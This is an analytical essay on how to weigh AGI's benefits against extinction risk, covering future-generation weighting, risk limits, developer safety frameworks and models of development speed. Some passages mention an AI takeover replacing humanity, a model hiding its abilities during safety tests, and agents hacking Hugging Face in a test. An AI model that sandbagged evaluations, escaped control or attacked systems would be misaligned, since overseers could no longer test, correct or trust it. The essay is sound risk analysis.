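That projection is reasonable for a world without AGI but much less reliable for one in which AGI cures ageing or computers run minds. Thorstad himself notes that digital populations might grow far faster than human ones. A scorer who credits AGI with ending disease shouldn't use today's demographic trends to measure how much would be lost through extinction.

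*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) defends the case for preventing extinction, citing an estimate of 10⁵² future people. Such large futures are hard to dismiss because we are uncertain which model is right. Suppose there is a 99% chance that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century and a 1% chance that it will last 500 million years. The expected number of future lives is then about 500 trillion, more than 12,000 times as many as in the pessimistic case alone. Thorstad argues instead that if careful researchers missed three important factors, they have probably missed others, and nobody knows which way those would change the answer.

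### If AI replaced humanity

An asteroid that killed everyone might leave Earth without intelligent life. Barnett argues that a takeover by AI would be different, because the systems that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation and might settle the galaxies. Extinction would still be a disaster for the eight billion people who died. But because the far future would not be empty, he would weigh those deaths against the lives that faster medical progress could save. He would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one.

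Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk covers the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or a drastic and permanent loss of that life's potential. A thriving AI civilisation might involve neither. Tarsney's model also measures only whether an intelligent civilisation exists, whether or not it is human.

The objection doesn't apply to every way that AI could kill everyone. If someone used AI to design a virus that wiped out humanity, there might be no machines able to carry on afterward. The same is true if an AI took over and later broke down.

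Even a lasting AI civilisation might have no value if its members weren't conscious. Barnett quotes Bostrom's phrase for this possibility, "a Disneyland without children". He sees no reason why only biological brains should produce moral value, and thinks advanced AI systems would probably have it too. He may be right, but nobody has shown that such systems would be conscious, or that their lives would go well.

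AI systems might also care about things that people find worthless, whereas each human generation shares a great deal with the next through genes and upbringing. Developers train AI on human writing and shape its behaviour, which might make its goals less alien, but if a system killed eight billion people, that would be strong evidence that its goals had gone wrong.

Barnett adds that delay is pointless for the far future if AI will eventually take over anyway. To matter in a billion years, the delay would have to change what kind of civilisation follows. It would probably do that only if people used it for safety research, which might give the first powerful systems better goals that later systems could inherit.

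The score depends on how valuable the AI civilisation would be on average, compared with a human one. If it were equally likely to be just as good or worthless, half the loss of future generations would remain. But a civilisation of computer minds could be far larger and happier than a human one, and anyone who gives that possibility enough weight could conclude that replacement makes the far future better. A scorer who can't tell whether replacement is more likely to make the far future better or worse doesn't know whether to add or subtract a huge value.

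### How small a weight still changes the answer

A funder can count future people in part. In the earlier example, which counted only people alive today, a year's delay that cut a 5% risk of extinction by a tenth caused 21 million more deaths than it prevented. Counting another 4.2 billion people at full weight, roughly as many as will be born in the next three decades, reverses that result.

The table shows how much weight each future person must get for the delay to be worthwhile. The middle column uses the earlier example of a project that saves 1 million lives, and it gives future people full weight.

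| Future lives if humanity survives | Break-even added risk for the project | Weight at which the delay is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 25 billion (low birth rates) | 1 in 33,000 | 17% |
| 40 billion (20% risk per century) | 1 in 48,000 | 11% |
| 1 trillion (1% risk per century) | 1 in 1 million | 0.4% |
| 10 trillion (0.1% risk per century) | 1 in 10 million | 0.04% |
| 50 quadrillion (500 million years on Earth) | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 12 million |
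| 10³⁰ (a billion years in the supercluster) | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 2 × 10²⁰ |

Thorstad's objections therefore shrink the loss of future generations without making it negligible. Even with the smallest future in the table, the break-even risk is a quarter of the 1 in 8,200 that applies when only present people count. Unpredictability also shrinks the loss without making it negligible if, as in Tarsney's model, each year brings some chance of erasing the difference a project made.

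Neutrality removes the loss completely, and replacement can too. With 1 trillion future lives, the delay would remain a mistake only if an AI civilisation were, on average, at least 99.6% as valuable as a human one. With 25 billion, the threshold would be 83%.

Giving future people full weight has repellent consequences. If 10³⁰ lives are at stake, sacrificing half the people alive today would be worthwhile to cut the risk of extinction by one in 10²⁰. Many people would reject any scoring method with this result, but they can do so and still give future people some weight. A funder who expected 1 trillion future people and gave each a weight of 1% would treat extinction as a little over twice as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. The year's delay would then be worthwhile, and the lives that bed nets save would still matter.

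## The case for limiting the risk whatever the benefits

Many people would refuse to sacrifice half of those now alive for the sake of future generations, because they think it is wrong to treat people that way, however large the total gain. Some apply the same reasoning to AGI and hold that a developer who endangers everyone must keep the danger below a limit, and that larger benefits don't raise the limit.

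*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone on board. The passengers would be mad to agree. But the driver has at least asked them, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people they may be endangering.

### Consent, fairness and compensation

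A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto over AGI would in effect ban it. Without a veto, some people bear a risk they refused, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

Such a vote would still leave out children, who have the most years to lose. Voters could also approve a 10% risk as easily as a 1% risk. The need for consent is therefore a reason to ask people first, but it can't be used to set the limit.

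A separate objection is that the risk is unfair. A mountaineer who takes a risk also gets to enjoy the climb, but people whom AGI's gains never reach face the same risk as the developer's shareholders. Sharing the gains more widely would make this fairer, but it would not reduce the risk.

Economists often defend a project by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but after extinction there would be nobody to compensate. A developer could in principle pay people beforehand. At $10 million per life, it would owe each person $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, or $82 billion for everyone alive. For a 1% risk, it would owe $820 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. No company could pay that, and people who would have refused the money would still have to bear the risk.

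### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

Philosophers have worked on imposed risk mostly within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right if one can justify it to each person. Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time and refuse to add them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. This is simple when everyone knows who will suffer what, but when harm is only possible, contractualists have to decide whether to judge an action by each person's prospects beforehand (the ex ante approach) or by the harms people end up with (the ex post approach).

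Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends ex ante contractualism. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out this example and then argues against the approach.

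If a healthy life is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would choose it, because he could tell every child that it was in their own best interest. But about 1,000 of the children will die, and each of them will have a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would. The ex post approach therefore favours the vaccine that leaves all million children with a paralysed leg.

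The same reasoning can permit a gamble on AGI. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of killing everyone immediately and otherwise gives each person 60 more years of life instead of 40. Each person's expected remaining life rises from 40 years to 57, so the ex ante approach allows the gamble, much as Bostrom's calculation does.

If some people would never get the treatment, they can fairly complain that the launch cuts their expected remaining life from 40 years to 38. But they don't get a veto, because contractualists side with whoever has the strongest complaint. A patient with one year left who stands to gain another twenty loses about 19 expected years if the launch never happens, so on these numbers the patient has the stronger complaint.

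The ex post approach fits AGI less well than it fits vaccines, even though it seems the natural basis for a strict limit on risk. When the vaccine fails or works independently for each child, somebody is practically certain to die. With AGI, there is a 95% chance that nobody dies and a 5% chance that everyone does. If only practically certain deaths count, the approach gives no reason to reject this gamble. But if every possible death counts at full strength, it would also rule out driving to work, which carries a small chance of killing someone.

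A contractualist who wants to forbid the launch but allow cars must find a way to discount complaints by their probability, and then say what probability is too high. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* suggests a way to do this within the ex post approach. It also argues that the complaints of people known to exist take priority over complaints that may turn out to belong to nobody.

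Rüger's objection to judging prospects beforehand is harder to answer. In the example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will splinter and disfigure the hostages inside. Each disfigured hostage would have a life worth 9.5 out of 10.

If everyone can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are slightly better when the villain shoots at the weak box (about 9.62 against 9.52), so Frick's approach lets someone die to spare 25 people a fairly minor injury. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque, and his objection is hard to dispute.

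The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that judging prospects gives known victims too much priority over statistical ones, while judging outcomes fails to respect the separateness of persons. Francis concludes that it is sometimes better to remove a small risk of serious harm to very many people than to save a few from the same harm for certain. This conclusion supports caution about AGI, but only because it gives weight to the number of people affected, which the limit was supposed to avoid.

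### Kent's limit for particle colliders

Physicists have already argued about how much extinction risk an experiment may carry. In 1999, before a new collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, two groups examined whether it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into strange matter. There were strong theoretical reasons to think it couldn't. The groups also pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and that the Moon and the stars still exist. From this, one group calculated that the risk over ten years was at most 1 in 50 million, and described the bound as safe.

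In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He stressed that the true risk might well be zero, but the bound alone couldn't show that. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". The other group had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

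Kent based his own limit on British policy on nuclear waste. For accidents that might typically kill about five people, regulators wanted operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million a year. Extinction would cause about a billion times as many deaths, so Kent divided the limit by a billion and concluded that the risk of extinction should be far below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Including 10¹⁷ future lives lowers the figure to 1 in 10²².

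Other people have named much looser limits. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have called off the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, though Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the number up. Some physicists favour an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would let AI development continue if the chance of extinction were below 2%, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter".

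| Limit on extinction risk | Expected deaths at the limit, among 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|
| Aaronson: 2% | 164 million |
| Compton: 3 in a million | 25,000 |
| Asteroid test: about 1 in a billion a year | 8 a year |
| Kent: far below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | far below 0.00001 a year |

The project that saves 1 million lives breaks even at a risk of 1 in 8,200. Aaronson's limit would allow the project at about 160 times that risk, while Kent's would block it even if the lives it saved were 100 billion times its expected deaths in a year.

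Kent rejects the asteroid test. He argues that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly defend itself by pointing out that almost everyone alive will die within 120 years anyway.

### Small risks that add up

The group with the 1 in 50 million bound also said the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each, so if the true risk per run were as high as the bound, the experiment would more likely than not destroy the Earth in that time.

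Häggström warns of the same mistake with AI. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one new model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for each of the competitors' models. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, the risk from each would have to be about 1 in 1,700. Real risks may not be independent, since a model that behaves well is some evidence that a similar one will. But limiting the risk of each release separately offers very little protection, and any limit has to cover every developer.

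### Precaution in international law

International law gives states a duty to act on catastrophic risk but sets no numerical limit on it. Druzin and colleagues base their case for regulating AI partly on the human right to life, which they read as requiring states to protect people from threats as well as not kill them. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law, though they acknowledge that its exact legal content is disputed. They also find that existing rules don't cover the danger. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, doesn't specifically address extinction.

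A state could meet a duty like this with safety tests and inspections while still allowing AGI. Precaution can also support building AGI quickly, because deaths from cancer that AGI might have prevented are irreversible too. The better argument for applying precaution to AGI is that a society can still decide to build it after waiting too long, but can't recover from extinction.

### What developers' safety frameworks limit

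Leading developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they test their models and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. In the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Under this wording, a company can still sell a model that crosses a threshold if it thinks its safeguards are good enough.

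OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, worked roughly this way. According to Häggström, OpenAI tested each model in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and rated the danger in each as low, medium, high or critical. The worst rating determined what the company could do with the model. The ratings didn't give a probability of catastrophe. They also left out benefits, so a model that might cure cancer would face the same restrictions as one that wrote advertisements, if their worst ratings were the same.

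*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats the lack of a stated probability as a serious weakness. One developer listed "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" and traced how a model might cause them. It scored 75% for describing its risk tolerance in words but only 22% for setting a risk tolerance overall. Striving to prevent an outcome is compatible with a 1% chance of it or a one in a billion chance. The assessment recommends stating both probability and severity, with severity measured in deaths for biological and chemical risks and in financial damage for cyberattacks.

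The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also leaves each company to define the risk it considers acceptable. Companies that sign commit to going ahead with a model only if its risk is acceptable by their own definition.

These are limits rather than scores, but the company that profits from a release also chooses the limit and judges whether the model stays within it. It can still allow for the benefits by choosing a looser limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) attributes this to the lack of a socially accepted risk tolerance for AI, which lets developers propose speculative thresholds that nobody can verify. Kent had the same complaint about physicists. He wanted the public to agree on limits well before an experiment, and experts with no stake in it to help decide whether it met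 them.

Even a well-chosen limit works only if someone notices when a model crosses it. Häggström points out that testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and that a capable enough model might hide its abilities during the tests.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, more than 800 public figures and AI experts called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. By July 2026 the statement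 had more than 71,000 signatures.

The statement gives no figure for an acceptable risk, and its conditions don't mention the size of the benefits. Expected benefits could still affect public buy-in, since voters who expect cures may accept more danger. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because developers could go ahead once they met the conditions. But anyone who thinks superintelligence can never be controlled would see those conditions as a ban.

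Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll that the institute released with the statement, in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure doesn't show that, because someone can want both regulation and rapid progress. The 64% figure is better evidence, though the institute campaigns on the issue.

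The prohibition would still allow most current AI, and several signatories say they want AI tools for medicine and science. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposes the narrower step of restricting how AI is used rather than the technology itself. Companies couldn't put AI systems in charge of critical infrastructure, or let them pursue open-ended real-world goals such as making as much money as possible, until someone had conclusively shown that the systems are safe. Both proposals put the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström also wants.

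### The deaths that a limit allows

The main objection to a limit is that delaying AGI also leads to deaths, perhaps as many as 62 million for each year of delay. Supporters of a limit can answer that a developer who builds a lethal machine kills people, while one who waits only fails to save them, and most people think killing is much worse.

This argument defends a company that holds back from building AGI more strongly than it defends a government that bans AGI, because the government is stopping others from attempting a rescue. But governments do stop rescuers who endanger bystanders. For example, they let ambulance drivers run red lights but not drive through crowds.

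The ambulance also shows why it is hard to set a limit on risk without considering benefits. The risk we allow people to impose on strangers depends on what they are trying to do. The law allows more risk in an emergency, which is why an ambulance may run a red light when a pizza van may not.

Kent concedes that no risk is worth taking without some benefit, and that a cost-benefit analysis might show his limit to be too strict, because an experiment has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives. But he insists that benefits can justify a risk but never make it negligible. Supporters of the collider had called the risk negligible, so they did not have to argue that the physics was worth the risk.

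Kent's own limit also depends on a judgment about benefits. Regulators who cared only about safety would have allowed no nuclear waste. They accepted a risk of one in a million a year because society wanted what nuclear power provides. Kent scales up the harm by a factor of a billion but keeps the benefit the same. Keeping it the same may be reasonable for a physics experiment, but it isn't for a technology that might cure most diseases.

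Aaronson's 2% limit explicitly depends on benefits, since he hopes that AI will protect humanity from other dangers. A low enough limit needs no such justification. Häggström would not worry about a 1 in 10³⁰ risk, because he thinks he is more likely to set off a global catastrophe each time he crosses the street.

He declines to name his own limit for AI, and he may not need to, because he puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, above every limit in the table. People who accept his estimate can disagree about the right limit and still agree that developers have exceeded it. The choice of limit does matter if the risk is 0.38%, the median estimate of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, since Aaronson would carry on at that level and Compton would stop.

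### Using a limit and a score together

A funder can use both the limit and the score, by rejecting any project above the limit and then scoring the rest in full. The scoring is needed because a project can fall within a loose limit and still be expected to kill more people than it saves. For example, a project that saved 1 million lives and added a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction would easily pass Aaronson's test, despite causing 8.2 million expected deaths.

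The limit is useful even to someone who trusts the formula, because the people who apply it make mistakes. A developer who overestimates the lives saved by a factor of ten can justify about ten times as much risk. A fixed limit caps the damage from such overestimates, provided that someone other than the developer estimates the risk.

Since risks accumulate, it makes sense to set the limit as a single budget shared by all AI projects. Suppose the world allowed them a total added risk of 1 in 10,000. One project might save 1 million lives and add a risk of 1 in a million, while another saves 100,000 lives and adds a risk of 1 in 100 million. The smaller project saves ten times as many lives per unit of risk, so it should go first if the budget is tight. The limit would set the total risk allowed, and projects would receive shares of it based on their scores. An international body would have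 to manage the budget, and none exists.

The two methods conflict when a project has a good score but exceeds the risk limit. A limit of one in a million would rule out a project that saved 1 million lives and added a 1 in 100,000 risk, even though its expected deaths are only 82,000. A strict defender of the limit has to give up the net gain of 918,000 lives or make the project ten times safer. Anyone who makes an exception because the benefits are so large is using the score alone again.

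## Whether faster AI development raises or lowers total risk

Whether we include catastrophic risk in a project's score or set a limit on it, the result depends on how much risk the project adds. People who agree on what to count still disagree about this amount, and some think capability work reduces risk.

A project's score should count how much the project changes the risk of extinction, not the total risk from AI. A project that leaves a 10% chance of extinction unchanged causes no expected deaths, while one that raises the chance from 1% to 1.1% causes 8.2 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion.

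Capability work changes the total mainly by bringing AI sooner, so its score depends on what speed does to risk.

### Risk from staying and risk from moving

State risk builds up each year the world spends in a dangerous condition, such as having nuclear weapons on alert. Transition risk comes once, when people move to a new technology, such as the first superintelligence. Faster AI development shortens exposure to state risk, but it may not change transition risk, or may raise it by leaving less time to prepare.

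The main model of how the two combine comes from the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a version from a year earlier, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with state risk alone. They assume that the danger in any year depends only on the technology the world has by then, and add it up over every stage of technology:

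> X = the sum, over all stages, of (annual risk at that stage × years spent there)

Humanity's chance of surviving is then e^(−X). If progress is twice as fast, the world spends half as long at each stage, so X halves. This holds even if the coming stages are more dangerous than the present one, because the world has to pass through them at either speed.

Faster development lowers total risk only if technology eventually becomes safe. If the annual risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping development has the same result. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help much either, since people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the following century again.

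### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect that it will. Let A be the most that people could consume with their technology, and x the share of A they actually consume. People give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky methods or paying for pandemic detection.

> Annual risk = k × A^α × x^β

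Here k is a constant, α measures how fast technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 2, as in their illustration, doubling technology doubles the risk, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology but kept its total consumption the same would be consuming half the share it did before, so its risk would halve overall.

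Whether people buy enough safety depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which is the same risk aversion that Jones's results depend on. With risk aversion above 1, people come to prefer safety to more consumption. The risk rises at first, then falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use to describe pollution that rises and then falls as countries grow richer. With risk aversion of 1 or less, people never buy enough safety, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

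One simulation assumes risk aversion of 1.5 and 2% annual growth in technology. The annual risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would skip ten years of danger, a combined risk of about 1.1%, and raise the chance of survival to about 65.7%. Some of the settings were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

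A modest transition risk could cancel that small gain. Suppose the leap brought AGI ten years sooner and the world lost ten years of safety work. If such work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, ten years of it would cut a 5% launch risk to 1.7%. Losing that work would add more than three percentage points of risk, about three times what the leap removes.

### When speed raises the risk

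The planner in this model responds to each new danger immediately and in the best possible way. The result changes if safety measures improve only with time, however fast technology advances. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures reduce the danger in proportion to the square of the time elapsed. Humanity then has some chance of surviving if technology grows more slowly than linearly, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster than that. AI resembles this example to the extent that legislators, inspectors and safety researchers need a fixed amount of time to do their work, regardless of how quickly developers move.

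Transition risk can be modelled with an exponent, ζ, that describes how the danger per year responds to the speed of progress. When ζ is 1, as in Jones's model, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years, so the total danger stays the same. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the danger per year, so the total doubles. When ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total.

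If society is already paying for safety and keeps choosing the best policy, a brief acceleration can lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. This result depends partly on single safety measures covering many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases does this, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their formula overstates the savings from sharing safety measures.

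The 2025 version of the paper also considers experiments that are more dangerous when run together than one after another, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog. In that case, faster growth raises transition risk, and there can be a limit to how fast the world should grow. But the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

People can also use wealth to make themselves safer only while they control how it is spent. When Growiec and Prettner model a danger that keeps rising with consumption, they assume that the world is run by an AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, so people cannot spend the extra income on protection.

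### Speeding up AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies to technology in general. It requires everything that affects the danger to accelerate in balance, and they state that it does not apply to speeding up only some technologies. For example, supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the danger more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also do not see their result as an argument against regulating risky technologies, because much of the safety in their model comes from strict regulation, which growth brings sooner.

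*AI acceleration*, a post about the 2024 version in the newsletter Faster, please!, goes further and ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk. The model has no separate term for AI, so it can't support that suggestion.

Speeding up AI alone needs a different argument, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes one. Synthetic biology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons may each bring a transition risk, and a superintelligence with good goals could help humanity through them. People would face only the risk from AI if superintelligence came first, but all of these risks if it came last.

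Suppose two other technologies each carry a 2% risk of extinction and AI carries 10%. The total risk is 10% if AI comes first and then eliminates the other two risks, and 13.6% if AI comes last. But if the extra time cut the risk from AI to less than about 6.3%, developing AI last would be safer. Governments might also delay the other dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a strategy that Bostrom calls differential technological development. This could allow more time for AI safety without increasing the danger from other technologies.

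The same strategy might apply within AI, where it would mean speeding up medical tools while holding back general systems. Barnett doubts that this would deliver the benefits. He expects AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to do much less for human health than general agents that can do many kinds of jobs. He argues that more medical research in 1925 wouldn't have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed things like large plants for liquefying helium. If he is right, general AI has larger direct benefits than narrow AI, but this doesn't show that getting general AI sooner would make anyone safer.

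### How long to wait while other dangers remain

Binder's 2021 model covers only AI and includes both the risk of launching a superintelligence and the background risk of extinction that humanity faces every year until the launch. In the model, a successful launch ends the background risk. Waiting makes the launch safer but exposes humanity to the background risk for longer.

> Chance of survival = chance of lasting until the launch × chance that the launch succeeds

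Another year's wait is worthwhile as long as it raises the second chance by a larger proportion than it lowers the first. The best time to launch is when the proportional gain from another year of safety work has fallen to the level of the background risk. If safety work reduces the launch risk at a constant rate r, and the background risk is b a year, this gives:

> Risk at launch = b ÷ (b + r)

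The formula resembles Bostrom's rule for maximising life expectancy, but uses humanity's chance of extinction instead of each person's chance of dying. The table gives the results for a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Background risk per year | Launch once the risk is below | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 92,000 | 93 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
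| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |

The first row uses an upper estimate, cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, of the risk from natural disasters such as asteroids. Even that estimate is small, so almost all the reason to hurry comes from human-made dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. These are a reason to hurry only if a superintelligence would remove them. Binder's rule depends only on whether humanity survives, so it leaves out the 62 million people who die each year during the wait.

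If waiting doesn't make AI any safer, r is zero and the formula favours launching immediately, even at a 99% risk, because a constant background risk eventually makes extinction certain and any chance of escaping it is better than none.

### The claim that someone else will build it anyway

Binder's rule is for humanity as a whole. A single developer may argue that its choice makes no difference, because a rival would build the same system. Suppose developers A and B can each build a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone. If one stops, the other finishes a month later, after slightly more safety work, and the risk falls to 9.9%.

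| | B builds | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 10% | 9.9% |
| A stops | 9.9% | 0% |

If each developer takes the other's plans as given, each counts an added risk of 0.1 percentage points. Together they count 0.2 points and leave out the other 9.8, although the world would face no risk if both stopped.

Each developer can also claim only one month of benefits. Even if AGI ended all deaths, it would save at most 5.2 million lives in that month, fewer than the 8.2 million expected deaths from 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk.

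This marginal calculation is correct if B would go ahead whatever A did. But rivals watch each other, and B may be hurrying because of A's progress. If there were a 5% chance that B would stop when A did, A's added risk would rise from 0.1 to about 0.6 points. Developers therefore need evidence about how their rivals would respond before claiming that stopping would be useless.

Economists sometimes use the Shapley value to divide a joint effect among the parties that cause it. It averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Developer A adds 9.9 points of risk if it joins first and 0.1 if it joins second, for an average of 5, as does developer B. This is a reasonable way to divide blame or liability. But A still needs to know its marginal risk to decide whether stopping alone would help, and a government considering a law that would stop both developers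 should count all 10 points.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its models, took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

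*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), cites the same policy as an example of the view, common among leading developers, that going slowly allows time to reduce the harm. A company can consistently hold this view and refuse to pause alone, if pausing would only give the lead to someone less careful. But if A and B both adopted a clause like Anthropic's and neither was far ahead, neither would pause, and the world would face the full 10% even if both would rather avoid it.

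### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Barnett thinks delay would achieve little. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because wide use revealed problems that engineers fixed in the next version. He sees the same pattern in language models, which have become better at doing what users want and at following safety guidelines. He thinks halting development would mostly interrupt that process.

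Learning from failures only works if people survive them. Investigators can study the wreckage of an aeroplane and correct the design, but if an AI system escapes human control and kills everyone, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Failures in weaker systems may serve as warnings, but only if stronger systems fail in the same ways. Tests on a model that is too weak to take over can't show what it would do if it were able to.

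In January 2026, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Barnett saw no evidence that current models were faking their good behaviour. The attack doesn't prove that the models had been hiding their intentions, and it gave developers a chance to learn from a failure that killed nobody. But the failure happened in a test rather than in ordinary use, so it also supports slower, more careful testing before release.

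Barnett's examples are a better argument for using AI than for developing it faster. Engineers take time to find faults and correct them. If new models arrive before anyone has understood the old ones, engineers will learn less from each generation.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear however many people use it. The developer can't undo an expansion, and waiting delays the gains. The developer may also gain more than society does if the technology turns out well, or bear less of the harm if it turns out badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who doesn't know everything the developer knows gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. The limit caps how far the developer may scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator changes it as evidence comes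 in.

Under such a cap, the developer can still choose to go more slowly to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and in the model this caution never leaves society worse off. An adaptive speed limit would allow much of the learning that Barnett wants while keeping each step small. But the model has only one developer and one regulator, so it can't show what to do about a rival in another country.

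### What an extra year or two would buy

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capabilities. He argued that a slowdown could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing, and that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger this more productive research removes, even though the value of any delay depends on it.

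In Gan's model, slowing AI development can raise total risk. The same progress takes more months, which adds state risk (the risk that builds up over time from existing models), while the danger of each step forward stays the same. A pause suspends the danger of new steps, but existing models remain a threat. Delay therefore lowers total risk only if it produces enough safety research to offset the longer exposure.

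Gan illustrates this with judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These cover the 18 months between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed, people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI in that time. In the example, a regulator wants to keep the risk near 1% a month but can allow only 12 months of delay before a rival might catch up. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times.

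If the developer used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If the research were half as productive, the task would take about 34 months, and the regulator could not meet both the safety target and the deadline.

Gan's solution is to do safety research first and then develop AI at the original pace. In the scenario, the developer's computing power quadruples each year, so if it starts a year late, it needs only an eighth of that power to keep to the original pace, instead of half. It can use the rest for more safety research. Even at the lowest productivity for which this plan meets both targets, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

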